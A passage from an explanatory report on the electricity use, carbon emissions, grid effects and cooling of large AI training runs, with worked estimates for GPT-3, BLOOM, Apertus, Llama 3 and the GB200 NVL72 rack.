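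For the Llama job, the server's rating overstates the power by 31 percent, while the sum of the GPUs' ratings understates it by 28 percent because it leaves out the CPUs, memory and fans. Across all the jobs, Newkirk and colleagues found average errors of 37 percent with the server rating and 27 percent with the GPU ratings. Their own formula, which predicts power from the number of calculations per training step, had an average error of about 11 percent.

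The image job with batches of 512 used 123 kilowatt-hours, while the job with the larger batches used 30. With the smaller batches, the GPUs spent much of their time waiting for data and the server drew less power, but the job took five times as long.

These measurements allow a better estimate for the run of 10²⁶ FLOP. The Llama job drew 974 watts per GPU, including the rest of the server, compared with the 1,071 watts that Epoch AI's first factor would give. At that rate, the servers would use 68 gigawatt-hours over 69 million GPU-hours. Adding 14 percent for other computing equipment and multiplying by a PUE between 1.1 and 1.4 gives a total of 85 to 108 gigawatt-hours.

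The main weakness is scale. The largest job in the table ran on 512 GPUs for less than an hour, and Newkirk and colleagues acknowledge that clusters of tens of thousands may behave differently. For 20,000 H100s training for 90 days, they calculate 68 gigawatt-hours from the server rating and 49 from their formula. The difference is almost four times the energy estimated for pretraining Apertus 1.0.

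### GPUs that are loaded but idle

A GPU that has nothing to do during a training run still uses a good deal of power. For *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026), Lei, Fernandez and colleagues recorded the power and activity of 756 GPUs in a university cluster every second for 31 days. They looked for periods of at least five seconds when a program was loaded on a GPU but did almost no computing and moved almost no data.

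In one example, an L40S, a cheaper NVIDIA data-center GPU, drew about 110 watts during such a pause and 35 watts after the program ended. During the pause, the GPU keeps its clock running fast so that it can resume work immediately. In a separate test, the clock was still running fast after 34 minutes.

Across all jobs of two hours or more, GPUs with a loaded program spent about a fifth of their time and used 10.7 percent of their energy in this state. Counting pauses of one second or more raises the energy share to 13.9 percent, and counting only those of ten seconds or more lowers it to 8.0 percent.

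Training jobs used 6 percent of their energy during pauses in the GPU's work, compared with 48 percent for jobs that answered users' requests, where the GPU has to wait for the next request. Nearly half of all the pauses followed heavy traffic between the GPU and the rest of its server, so programs were probably waiting for data in those cases.

The university's mixed cluster had only 24 H100s and ran many small research jobs, so a company that trains one large model for months may keep its GPUs busier. But the interruptions in the Apertus logs suggest that large runs also have a lot of waiting time. The FLOP method leaves out the energy used during these pauses unless the speed is averaged over the whole run. Rated power gives an overestimate, since the university's GPUs used only 41.6 percent of the energy they would have used at full rated power all month.

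### GPT-3 and BLOOM

Estimates for older models went wrong in several of these ways. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, has 175 billion weights and took 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP to train. Patterson and colleagues put its energy at 1,287 megawatt-hours, using measurements that OpenAI supplied. Each V100 reached 24.6 trillion FLOP per second and drew 330 watts, including its share of the server's other parts. With 10,000 GPUs, the run took 14.8 days:

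$$10{,}000\times 14.8\times 24\ \text{hours}\times 330\ \text{watts}\times 1.10\approx 1{,}290\ \text{megawatt-hours}$$

The 1.10 is the data center's power usage effectiveness (PUE). OpenAI measured the speed, power, total FLOP and PUE, but apparently not the duration, so the 14.8 days probably come from the FLOP method. That would explain why the two methods agree so well here.

Before these measurements came out, *Carbontracker* (2020) estimated only 189 megawatt-hours for GPT-3. Most of the error came from assuming that every V100 ran at a full 130 trillion FLOP per second, 5.3 times the actual speed. The estimate also used the GPU's rating of 250 watts, which leaves out the rest of the server, and this lowered the result by another factor of 1.3.

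Outside estimates can also be far too high. Patterson and colleagues found that an earlier study's estimate of emissions from Google's automated search for better network designs was 88 times too high. This was mainly because the study assumed full-size training runs where Google had used small test versions.

The same measurements showed that Google's TPU v3 did twice as much work per watt as the V100 GPU in real training runs of large language models, although the V100 was rated to do 1.5 times as much as the TPU. Most of the researchers worked at Google, but the GPU figures came from OpenAI.

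BLOOM, an open model from 2022 with 176 billion weights, is almost the same size as GPT-3. An international group of researchers trained it on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. *BLOOM* (2022) gives its energy as 433 megawatt-hours for 1.08 million GPU-hours on A100s. That is a third of GPT-3's energy, and newer chips explain part of the difference. But the figure averages 400 watts per GPU, which is the A100's rated power, so it seems to cover the GPUs alone, while GPT-3's includes whole servers and cooling.

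The BLOOM team counted idle consumption separately, for the whole computing cluster, and found that it caused 1.8 times the emissions of the training electricity. If both came from the same grid, idle equipment used roughly 780 megawatt-hours. Cluster-wide idle consumption is a much broader category than the pauses in the university study, so the two can't be compared directly.

### Apertus and other recent runs

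Two other open projects have published detailed accounts in 2026. Lucie is a French model with 7 billion weights, which also trained on Jean Zay, in the supercomputer's newer H100 section. Olmo 3 is a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle. The watts in this table are total energy divided by GPU-hours:

| Run | Million GPU-hours | GPU | Megawatt-hours | Watts per GPU | What the energy covers |
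|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.55 | V100 | 1,287 | 362 | Servers, cooling and losses |
| BLOOM | 1.08 | A100 | 433 | 400 | Apparently GPUs only |
| Apertus 1.0, 70 billion weights | 8.8 | GH200 | 5,000 | 560 | GPUs and CPUs |
| Apertus 1.5, both models | 2.0 | GH200 | 1,100 | 560 | GPUs and CPUs |
| Lucie, 7 billion weights | 0.57 | H100 | 520 | 904 | Servers, storage, cooling and losses |
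| Olmo 3, 32 billion weights | 1.05 | H100 | 1,423 | 1,355 | Whole data center |

The last four runs used GPUs of the same generation, yet the power per GPU varies by a factor of 2.4. Much of the difference comes from what each project counted. At Lucie's 904 watts per GPU, Apertus 1.0 would have used 8 gigawatt-hours, and at Olmo 3's 1,355 watts it would have used 12. The real total is probably closer to the lower figure, because CSCS limits the power of its modules and cools them with water from Lake Lugano.

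In *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model*, Léobet, Lavallée and Lorré (2026) base Lucie's figure on electricity meter readings. They extrapolated 273 days of readings to a full year, which gave 8,512 megawatt-hours for computing and storage in the H100 section and 1,787 for cooling and power equipment. Dividing the total by the 11.4 million GPU-hours that researchers used in a year gives 904 watt-hours per GPU-hour.

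This approach avoids most of the problems described above. It needs no assumption about power, and it spreads the energy of idle GPUs over the hours in use. But it assigns every job the same average, so a job that works the GPUs unusually hard appears to have used less energy than it did. Language model training may well be such a job.

Lucie's GPU-hours are also surprisingly high. By the rule of 6 FLOP per weight per token, training it on 2.3 trillion tokens takes about 10²³ FLOP. Over 575,000 GPU-hours, that averages only about 5 percent of an H100's peak speed. Either the count includes much work besides the final run, or the GPUs were idle much of the time. Apertus 1.0 took about 70 times as many calculations as Lucie and used ten times the energy.

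For Olmo 3, *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) also counts the work around pretraining. The final runs for both model sizes took 1,947 megawatt-hours in total and caused 647 tons of emissions. Generating artificial training texts on Frontier, an American supercomputer, caused another 675 tons. As with the 9 million GPU-hours for Apertus, the energy used in the main training run is a poor measure of what the model took to develop.

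### Electricity and carbon emissions

Emissions are a separate question, because the same amount of electricity can cause very different amounts of carbon dioxide. The calculation multiplies the energy by the emissions per kilowatt-hour, which usually include other greenhouse gases, converted to the equivalent amount of carbon dioxide. For the 5 gigawatt-hours of Apertus 1.0, the results on different grids would be:

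| Electricity supply | Grams per kilowatt-hour | Metric tons for 5 gigawatt-hours |
|---|---|---|
| France, 2024 | 21.7 | 109 |
| Jean Zay's supply, as used for BLOOM | 57 | 285 |
| United States average | 385 | 1,925 |
| Australia, 2022 | 610 | 3,050 |

Alps runs on hydropower, and *Apertus* describes CSCS as almost carbon neutral. Training on the same equipment would have used the same 5 gigawatt-hours wherever its electricity came from.

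Training GPT-3 took three times as much electricity as training BLOOM but caused 22 times the emissions (552 tons compared with 25), mostly because GPT-3's electricity came from a more carbon-intensive grid. Meta's *LLaMA* (2023) applies the average carbon intensity of the American grid to every model it compares, wherever the model was trained. Its emissions estimates therefore reflect differences in energy use but not in location.

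For *OLMo* (2024), an earlier project from the Allen Institute, the estimated carbon emissions depended on where the model was trained. The team trained one copy of a 7-billion-weight model in Australia and another on LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland that runs on renewable energy. It counted 610 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour in Australia and zero on LUMI.

Even a single place can have several defensible emissions figures. For Iowa, Newkirk and colleagues give a regional average of 428 grams per kilowatt-hour, but 806 for the power plants that adjust their output as demand changes. The second figure may be more appropriate for a new data center, because its demand adds to what the grid already supplies. Google subtracts the clean energy it buys on the same grid in the same hour, which reduced the figure for its Iowa data center from 478 grams to 80.

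Manufacturing the equipment also causes emissions, which make up a larger share of the total where electricity is clean. Léobet and colleagues estimate Lucie's total emissions at 21 tons. Equipment accounted for 46 percent of that, mostly from making the computers, storage, power and cooling equipment. If the electricity had been as carbon-intensive as the American average, it alone would have caused 200 tons of emissions, and equipment's share would have been about 5 percent.

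The equipment's 46 percent share depends on how long the servers last. Léobet and colleagues spread the emissions from making them over ten years, six of heavy use and four of lighter use. If the operator scrapped the servers after five years, the equipment's share would rise to about 55 percent.

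## Power swings in the training of Llama 3

How quickly a cluster's power draw changes can matter more to the electricity grid than how much energy it uses in total. In 2024, Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion weights, on about 16,000 H100s. The GPUs worked in step on one job, so their power draw tended to rise and fall together. Meta reports in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that when tens of thousands of GPUs change their power draw at once, a data center's power can change by tens of megawatts in an instant, "stretching the limits of the power grid."

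By contrast, most large groups of electrical devices, such as a city's refrigerators, switch on and off at different times, so most of the changes in their power use cancel out. The same is true of ordinary data centers, where servers are busy at different times, according to NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI*.

Suppose each of 16,000 GPUs spends a fifth of its time drawing 400 watts less than usual. If the drops come at random moments, the total typically strays only about 20 kilowatts from its average. If all the GPUs drop together, the load falls at once by

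$$16{,}000\times 400\ \text{watts}=6.4\ \text{megawatts}$$

### One training step

Llama 3's training steps probably lasted about six seconds. For most of the run, each batch contained 16 million tokens. By the rule of 6 FLOP per weight per token, each batch takes 39 quintillion FLOP, and 16,000 H100s at 40 percent of their peak rate do 6.4 quintillion per second.

The next table shows the power drawn during a training step and during two rarer events. It uses the H100's rating of 700 watts and an idle power of about 100 watts, which *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) gives as typical. The 300 watts for the gradient exchange is an assumption that matches the 400-watt drop above.

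| Phase | What the GPUs do | Watts per GPU | Megawatts for 16,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | Matrix products | About 700 | 11.2 |
| Backward pass | Twice as many matrix products | Up to 700, less steady | Up to 11.2 |
| Gradient exchange | Combine their gradients and wait for the slowest GPU | 300 | 4.8 |
| Checkpoint | Save the weights to storage | 100 or more | 1.6 or more |
| Restart after a fault | Wait, then reload the last checkpoint | 100 or more | 1.6 or more |

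After the exchange, the GPUs update their weights and start the next forward pass together. A GPU can exceed its rated power for up to about 50 milliseconds, as long as its average over a second stays within the limit.

The drop at each step may have been smaller than in the table, because Meta's software exchanged some of the data while the GPUs were still calculating. The largest drops come when the whole job stops. If each of the 16,000 GPUs then drew 600 watts less, power would fall by 9.6 megawatts, plus any drop from the rest of the servers. Meta's "tens of megawatts" refers to more GPUs than that.

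Meta counted 466 interruptions to the job in 54 days, or one every 2.8 hours on average. It had planned 47 of them, for example to update software. Confirmed or suspected hardware faults caused about 78 percent of the 419 unplanned interruptions. Meta attributes 58.7 percent of the 419 to the GPUs and their memory, but the individual counts it lists add up to 268, or 64 percent. A single failed GPU could force all 16,000 to restart. Software handled nearly all the restarts, and the cluster still spent more than 90 percent of its time on useful training.

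The weather had a much milder effect. Training speed varied by 1 to 2 percent over the day because the GPUs adjusted their clock speeds in the midday heat. This was equivalent to losing 160 to 320 GPUs for part of the day, but the change took hours, so the grid could easily adjust to it.

### Swings that match the grid's own frequencies

Power plants have to produce as much electricity as customers use at every moment. Generators speed up when demand suddenly drops, raising the grid's frequency above its normal value of 60 hertz (cycles per second) in North America, and slow down when demand suddenly returns. NVIDIA writes that power plants can take between one and 90 minutes to respond to a sudden increase.

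A single change of 6.4 megawatts makes little difference to a regional grid that supplies 100,000. Repeated changes can do more harm, for the same reason that small pushes at the right moments can move a child's swing a long way. Groups of generators have natural frequencies at which they oscillate against one another. Shamseldein, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Impacts of Large Loads*, distinguish three ranges:

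| Frequency of the swings | What can start to oscillate |
|---|---|
| Below about 1 hertz | Groups of generators at opposite ends of long transmission lines |
| About 1 to 2.5 hertz | Generators close together, such as those in one power plant |
| 5 hertz and above | The shafts between turbines and generators, which can fail from repeated twisting |

In a simple oscillator, pushes at the natural frequency produce a response 1/(2ζ) times as large as a steady push of the same strength would. The damping ratio ζ measures how quickly oscillations die away. If ζ is 0.05, the response is ten times as large.

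Only the part of a power swing that repeats at the natural frequency has this effect. If the load switches between two levels that are ΔP apart, and spends a share d of each step at the higher one, the part that repeats once per step has an amplitude of

$$\frac{2\,\Delta P}{\pi}\sin(\pi d)$$

*A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* calculates a power swing of 66.7 megawatts for 100,000 H100s that drop to idle power for a fifth of each training step. The part of the swing at the step frequency has an amplitude of about 25 megawatts. Much of the rest repeats at two, three or more times that frequency, so one training job can excite several natural frequencies at once.

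Choukse, Warrier and colleagues at Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA measured these frequencies in a large training job on H100s (*Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, 2025). They found most of the variation between 0.2 and 3 hertz, which covers the two lower ranges in the table but not the shafts' frequencies.

Six-second steps repeat at about 0.16 hertz, the lowest natural frequency that Choukse and colleagues mention. But Meta started the run with batches of 4 million tokens, each of which would have taken about 1.5 seconds on the same number of GPUs, or 0.66 hertz. Because the frequency can change during a run, a utility can't protect itself by ruling out only one.

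Such oscillations can travel far through a grid. In January 2019, a faulty unit at a Florida power plant, rather than a training run, produced swings of about 200 megawatts, which set off oscillations in the wider grid. They stopped only when the operator shut the unit down, and they caused no serious disruption.

Engineers have also recorded oscillations that came from data centers. Yazdanpanah (2025), in *Reliability Issues Observed with Large Loads*, reports two cases from ERCOT, the Texas grid operator. The first, in July 2024, was about 40 megawatts. The second, that October, was about 50 megawatts and repeated about 23 times per second. Zhang and Rose (2026), also at ERCOT, cite another that repeated 14.7 to 14.8 times per second on the network of Dominion Energy, a Virginia utility.

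These cases are weak evidence about training steps, which last seconds. ESIG, an association of grid engineers, notes that electronic signals from backup power equipment can also cause oscillations. But the cases show that a computing load can cause grid oscillations at frequencies high enough to threaten generator shafts.

The cause of power swings can be hard to recognize. In a case studied by Vanfretti (2026), engineers noticed swings at a data center's substation after a nearby line failed. The swings looked like instability in the grid, but longer records showed that the data center's own load was rising and falling in cycles.

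### Data centers that disconnect

The largest disturbances so far came from data centers that disconnected from the grid. Data centers monitor the voltage they receive and switch to batteries or generators when it looks abnormal. Many use similar equipment and settings, so a brief dip in voltage can make them all switch at once.

On July 10, 2024, a fault on a transmission line led to the loss of about 1,500 megawatts of load in Northern Virginia, much of it from data centers. The grid's frequency rose to 60.047 hertz. Shamseldein and colleagues consider this manageable because the eastern North American grid is large and had plenty of reserves. A similar loss followed in February 2025.

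On July 22, 2026, a loss more than twice as large followed the failure of a single 230-kilovolt line. According to PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and other states, protective equipment correctly disconnected the line, but data centers switched 2,970 megawatts to their backup supplies. This drop in load raised the voltage, and data centers drawing another 1,099 megawatts disconnected in response. PJM's total load fell from 99,984 to 96,205 megawatts. The operators reduced generation and restored the balance within nine minutes.

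PJM doesn't say in its account what the data centers were computing, and this sequence could happen without AI training. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, blamed the voltage settings and said the sites were disconnecting too early. ESIG compares the problem to the North American blackout of 2003, when generators' protection settings made sense for each machine but together took many offline at once.

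Training can also cause a sudden loss of load when there is no fault on the grid. E&E News' *AI power demand creates ‘high likelihood, high impact’ grid risks* reports that a large training site's demand may fall by 300 megawatts within moments at the end of a phase and return just as suddenly. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid, classes this risk as critical.

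### New rules for computing loads

In September 2025, NERC recommended practices for connecting large loads, and the replies showed that grid companies generally lacked adequate procedures for data centers. In May 2026, it issued a stronger alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), which lists seven actions for grid companies. They include asking each data center how fast its load can change and whether it will train AI models, installing recorders there, and studying what would happen if several sites disconnected at the same time.

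Grid companies had to acknowledge the alert and report on their progress, but NERC could not penalize them for failing to act. In July, NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) attributed the urgency to load reductions and oscillations that happen within seconds and leave operators little or no time to respond.

On July 16, six days before the Virginia event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC to submit a first set of enforceable standards by the end of 2026. Walton (2026), in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*, reports that a draft passed its final ballot in October. The draft would apply to computing loads of at least 50 megawatts that connect at 100 kilovolts or more. Patel (2026), in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, reports that NERC and PJM each submitted proposals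 to FERC in November.

A PJM manager said in August that the first set would not specify which voltage dips data centers must tolerate without disconnecting. NERC expects to add that requirement in 2027. The 50-megawatt threshold would also exclude a standalone cluster like Llama 3's, because 16,000 H100s and their servers draw about 16 megawatts at the rate Newkirk and colleagues measured.

### Filling the gaps with extra calculations

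Utilities can limit how fast a site's power draw changes, how much it varies over short periods, and how strongly it swings at certain frequencies. Choukse and colleagues compare three ways to meet such limits.

The quickest remedy to introduce is software that gives a GPU extra work whenever its power drops. One such program, Firefly, checks the GPU's activity every millisecond. When activity falls, it starts matrix multiplications whose results nobody needs, and it stops them when training resumes. It could raise a GPU's power to the rated level.

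Firefly slowed training by less than 5 percent but occupied many CPU cores. The extra program shares parts of the GPU with the training job, so a fault in one can crash the other. The electricity used for the extra calculations is wasted.

*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler version that Meta later used at a 150-megawatt site with 83,000 GB200 GPUs. Meta's power sensors were too slow to detect each gap, so the filler program runs all the time and can add nearly 800 watts per GPU. It sends a stream of instructions to the tensor cores and measures how long they take. If they take longer than usual, which implies that the training job needs the same circuits, the filler backs off. It uses only numbers already in the registers, so it doesn't compete for memory.

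This slowed applications by less than 3 percent and removed the training pulses from the site's power curve. It is the strongest test result for any of these methods, because Meta ran the test on a very large training cluster rather than in a simulator.

### Power smoothing inside the GPU

NVIDIA built a similar function into the GB200. The operator sets how fast each GPU's power may rise and fall, the minimum power it draws during a job, and how long it holds that minimum after the work stops. The GPU's own power controller reacts much faster than outside software and interferes less with training.

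The H100s that trained Llama 3 did not have this feature, but the earlier example shows what it would cost. The GPUs draw 700 watts for four fifths of each step and 300 watts for the rest, an average of 620 watts. With a minimum of 90 percent of rated power, or 630 watts, the average rises to 686:

| Minimum power | Lowest watts per GPU | Swing for 16,000 GPUs | Extra GPU energy |
|---|---|---|---|
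| None | 300 | 6.4 megawatts | 0 |
| 65 percent of rating | 455 | 3.9 megawatts | 5 percent |
| 90 percent of rating | 630 | 1.1 megawatts | 11 percent |

Choukse and colleagues found nearly the same increase in energy use, 10.5 percent, when they simulated a 90 percent minimum on the power curve of a real training job. On actual GB200s, they tested only a 65 percent minimum, with an artificial load that switched on and off. The GPUs followed the settings, but the test doesn't show how well the feature handles the irregular pattern of real training.

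It also can't meet the strictest limits. The minimum can't exceed 90 percent of the rating, and short peaks can reach at least 110 percent, so power can still vary by at least 20 percent of the rating. If a utility allows a 100-megawatt job to vary by only 10 megawatts, the operator needs another method as well.

Researchers disagree about how long the feature lasts. The GB200 has a counter that tracks the feature's limited lifetime, which Choukse and colleagues call reasonable compared with a GPU's typical five years. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* gives a service life of one to two years, depending on use, and calls such features impractical in the long run. Oracle uses its own filler software, while some of the more optimistic researchers work for NVIDIA. Neither side has published results from years of use.

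### Storing energy in the rack

Storage avoids most of the waste. Capacitors or batteries charge while the GPUs wait and discharge while they calculate, so the grid supplies constant power at the average level, which can also lower a site's peak demand. Choukse and colleagues prefer to put the storage in each rack, where it protects the rest of the site's electrical equipment from the swings, but they tested this only in simulation.

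Smoothing the regular swings requires little storage. In the example, the grid would supply a steady 620 watts per GPU. During the 1.2 seconds of gradient exchange, the GPU uses 300 watts and the storage absorbs the other 320, for a total of 384 joules, or about a tenth of a watt-hour.

A sudden stop needs much more storage. If the job fails and the GPU drops to 100 watts, but the utility wants the load to fall evenly over one minute, the storage has to absorb an average of 260 watts for 60 seconds. That is 15,600 joules, about 40 times as much. Storage of that size is expensive and takes up space in the rack, and the site would use its full capacity only occasionally.

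Choukse and colleagues therefore recommend using rack storage to handle the regular swings and having the GPUs burn extra power during starts and stops. NVIDIA has done much the same in its GB300 racks, which combine limits on rising power, energy storage and extra GPU work. For still larger sites, Choukse and colleagues suggest adding big batteries outside the racks.

Changing the timing of the work requires no new equipment. *Phase-Coordinated Model Predictive Control for AI Training Power Smoothing* (2026) proposes delaying the start of some jobs by a few seconds so that one job's power peaks coincide with another's dips. The delay hardly matters to a job that runs for hours, and the method avoids the battery wear that constant charging causes. However, it needs several jobs, so it can't help a cluster that devotes all its GPUs to one model.

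Training could also be less synchronized, as in Google's DistBelief, where the copies of a network didn't wait for one another. Choukse and colleagues encourage research on this approach but note that these methods can reduce accuracy or make training less reliable.

### Public power traces

Testing these remedies requires power traces, which record how a GPU's power changes from moment to moment. Most public datasets contain only total energy. *LLM-PowerTrace* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) contains the power of each GPU, recorded every tenth of a second, for 1,788 fine-tuning runs, which train an existing model further, and 405 runs that answered requests.

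The traces show the phases of a training step clearly. Power is high during the short forward pass, varies more during the longer backward pass, and drops sharply whenever the program saves a checkpoint. Larger models and batches raise the power only until the GPU reaches its limit, after which the work takes longer. The H100 and H200 use less energy per token than older GPUs, but their power changes more steeply.

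The main fine-tuning runs used only four GPUs each, so they can't reproduce the waiting when thousands of servers exchange gradients over a network. Ten readings per second are also too few to capture oscillations faster than 5 hertz, the frequency at which they begin to endanger generator shafts.

### Cutting power on request

A training site could also help the grid by using less power when demand is high. NVIDIA's *Blowing Off Steam* describes work in the UK by the company Emerald AI with NVIDIA, the research institute EPRI, the network operator National Grid and the cloud company Nebius. They showed that an AI site could automatically reduce its power during peak demand while its most important jobs kept running. NVIDIA gives the example of half-time in a 2021 football match between England and Germany, when British viewers switched on their kettles and demand rose by about 1 gigawatt.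 AI sites with a total load of 5 gigawatts could offset that rise if each cut its load by a fifth.

Meta's site already has much of the necessary machinery, although Meta uses it to protect its own equipment and not at the grid's request. When part of the site reaches 97 percent of its power limit, a program called Dimmer lowers the power limits of the GPUs there. In one test, Ardestani and colleagues cut the limit for a group of servers by 22 percent and started an important job on some of them. Dimmer reduced the average power of the servers running less important jobs by about 7 percent.

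In synchronous training, it is best to spread a power reduction evenly across the GPUs. To save 1.6 megawatts on a cluster like Llama 3's, the operator could reduce the power of each of the 16,000 GPUs by 100 watts. Reducing a quarter of them by 400 watts each would directly save the same amount but slow those GPUs far more, and the other 12,000 would have to wait for them at every step.

Small cuts in power slow training relatively little. When Meta raised its GPUs' power limit by 6 percent, from 960 to 1,020 watts, performance improved by only 2 to 3 percent, so reversing the change should reduce performance by about as much. But a lower electricity bill is a weak reason to accept such cuts, because the chips and buildings cost far more than the power. A larger or earlier grid connection in return might be more persuasive, since Ardestani and colleagues describe power supply as the main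 limit on building new AI sites.

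## Cooling the GB200 NVL72 rack

NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 holds 72 GPUs in one rack, a cabinet about 60 centimeters wide and a little over 2 meters high. The rack draws about 120 kilowatts, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware*, a guide to the version sold as the DGX GB200, and nearly all of that power turns into heat. The GPUs account for 86 kilowatts at full rating. The rest goes to 36 CPUs, the NVLink switches, network cards, storage, fans and power supplies.

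Companies that build or equip the rack plan for slightly more. Supermicro (2025) lists an operating power of 125 to 135 kilowatts, and Vertiv (2024), which makes cooling and power equipment, designed a site for 130 kilowatts per rack. The rack's eight power shelves supply 33 kilowatts each. Four are spares, so the other four can deliver 132 kilowatts.

Few data centers have racks as dense as the GB200 NVL72. In *Global Data Center Survey 2026*, Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) found that the most common rack density was 4 to 5 kilowatts, as it had been for more than a decade. Three quarters of the operators surveyed had no rack of 30 kilowatts or more. Even racks of NVIDIA's previous generation were much less dense. NVIDIA's *Planning a Data Center Deployment* recommends four air-cooled H100 servers per rack, for a total of 32 GPUs and 40.8 kilowatts.

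### Why the GPUs sit so close together

NVIDIA put the 72 GPUs in one rack to keep the cables between them short, although it could have cooled them with air if it had spread them over three racks of 40 kilowatts each. Each GPU exchanges up to 1.8 terabytes per second with the others over NVLink, and at such speeds an electrical signal in a copper cable fades within a few meters. Longer links need optical fiber, with a transceiver at each end to convert between electrical signals and light.

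In a speech quoted in *Nvidia's Optical Boogeyman* (Patel and Nishball, 2024), Huang said that the transceivers for optical NVLink connections would have used 20 kilowatts per rack, a sixth of the rack's total. The rack instead uses 5,184 copper cables, which Huang said total 2 miles in length, or about 60 centimeters per cable on average.

Before this design, NVLink could connect at most eight GPUs, according to NVIDIA. The new rack lets programmers split a layer across 72 GPUs, nine times as many, without using the slower network. The rack still uses optical links, because each GPU has a port for traffic to other racks, as Patel and Nishball point out.

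### Ten cubic meters of air or three liters of water

The flow needed to cool a rack depends on how much heat each liter of air or water can absorb:

$$\text{flow}=\frac{\text{heat per second}}{\text{heat capacity}\times\text{temperature rise}}$$

Warming a cubic meter of air by one degree Celsius takes about 1,200 joules. Warming one liter of water by one degree takes about 4,190. If the air or water may warm by 10 degrees on its way through a 120-kilowatt rack, the flows are

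$$\frac{120{,}000}{1{,}200\times 10}=10\ \text{cubic meters of air per second}\qquad\frac{120{,}000}{4{,}190\times 10}\approx 2.9\ \text{liters of water per second}$$

For the same rise, the other racks need proportionally less:

| Rack | Kilowatts | Air (cubic meters per second) | Water (liters per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common in the 2026 survey | 4 to 5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Four H100 servers | 40.8 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
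| GB200 NVL72 | 120 | 10 | 2.9 |

For its H100 servers, NVIDIA requires at least 4.445 cubic meters of air per minute for each kilowatt. At that rate, 120 kilowatts would require 8.9 cubic meters per second, and the air would warm by about 11 degrees.

Moving 10 cubic meters of air per second through a completely open rack front would require an average air speed of about 7.5 meters per second, a moderate breeze. Trays, cables and components block much of the front, so the air between them would have to move faster. According to NVIDIA, the air would have to move at "near-gale speeds" or be chilled below freezing.

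Fan power is another obstacle. In a given channel, the pressure a fan must supply rises with roughly the square of the airflow, so its power rises with roughly the cube. Going from 40.8 to 120 kilowatts in the same rack would require 2.9 times as much air, and therefore about 25 times the fan power. Letting the air warm more as it passes through the rack would reduce the airflow needed, but the components at the back would then sit in hotter air.

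In the GB200 rack, liquid cools the GPUs, CPUs and NVLink switches, while fans cool the network cards and storage. Vertiv's site design has 48 GPU racks of 130 kilowatts each and 48 supporting racks of 14 kilowatts each, and removes 28 percent of their combined heat with air. If the supporting racks rely entirely on air, each GPU rack still releases about 26 kilowatts into the room, several times the total heat of a common server rack. For the GB300, the next version of the rack, Lenovo's figures are 118 kilowatts removed by liquid and 18 by air.

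### From the chip to the outside air

Masanet (2026), in *Estimating data center water use*, describes cooling systems as a chain of loops, each of which passes heat to the next. For the liquid-cooled part of the rack, the chain looks like this:

1. Heat flows from the GPU into a cold plate, a metal block with narrow channels for coolant, which is usually water mixed with glycol. This is direct-to-chip liquid cooling. A GPU at 1,200 watts needs about 1.7 liters of water per minute for a 10-degree rise.
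2. Pipes called manifolds run up and down the rack, bring coolant to every tray and collect it again.
3. The warm coolant goes to a coolant distribution unit (CDU), which contains the pumps and a heat exchanger. There the coolant gives up its heat to a separate stream of facility water through thin metal walls, and the two liquids never mix. Supermicro offers a 250-kilowatt unit that fits in a rack and a 1.3-megawatt unit that serves a row.
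4. The facility water carries the heat out of the data hall, either directly to equipment outdoors or to a chiller.
5. Outdoors, a dry cooler or an evaporative tower releases the heat into the air.

A dry cooler works like a car radiator. Fans blow outside air over coils of warm water, and the water cannot get colder than that air. In an evaporative tower, water trickles down through a stream of air and some of it evaporates, which can cool the rest below the air temperature. In 40°C air at 20 percent humidity, the water can cool to about 23°C.

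If neither can make the water cold enough, the site needs a chiller, which works like a refrigerator. A compressor pumps heat from the facility water into a hotter stream, and a tower or an air-cooled coil then removes that heat along with the compressor's own.

The next table estimates the electrical power these stages need to remove 120 kilowatts of heat. The first two rows use figures from *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling* (Zhang, Masanet and Wang, 2026). The chiller rows assume that each kilowatt-hour of electricity moves six or three kilowatt-hours of heat. This range is consistent with Epoch AI's remark that chillers can differ in efficiency by a factor of two.

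| Equipment | Kilowatts |
|---|---|
| Coolant pumps, in an advanced design | 0.6 to 1.2 |
| All pumps and outdoor fans, in a good current system that needs no chiller | 6 to 7 |
| Compressor of an efficient chiller | 20 |
| Compressor of an inefficient chiller | 40 |

The compressor is by far the most expensive part to run, so the main way to save electricity is to use it less.

### Warmer water, less refrigeration

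Each step in the chain needs a temperature difference, because heat only flows from warmer to colder matter. Suppose the outside air is at 35 degrees. A dry cooler might bring the facility water down to 40, and the heat exchanger in the CDU might then cool the rack's coolant to 45. The coolant warms to 55 degrees as it passes through the rack. If the chip runs 30 degrees hotter than the coolant next to it, it reaches 75 to 85 degrees, which a processor can tolerate.

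If the rack instead required coolant at 25 degrees, the same equipment would work without a chiller only when the outside air was at 15 degrees or below. On the 35-degree day, a chiller would have to provide the rest of the cooling. Air-cooled servers usually need a chiller on such days too. NVIDIA's H100 servers require intake air no warmer than 30 degrees, and the recommended maximum is 27.

Liquid coolant can be warmer than cooling air because it absorbs heat much more readily and flows within millimeters of the chip. It can therefore remove the same heat with a smaller temperature difference between the chip and the coolant.

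Warmer water also helps when the chiller does run. The least work a refrigerator needs to move heat is proportional to the temperature gap it has to bridge:

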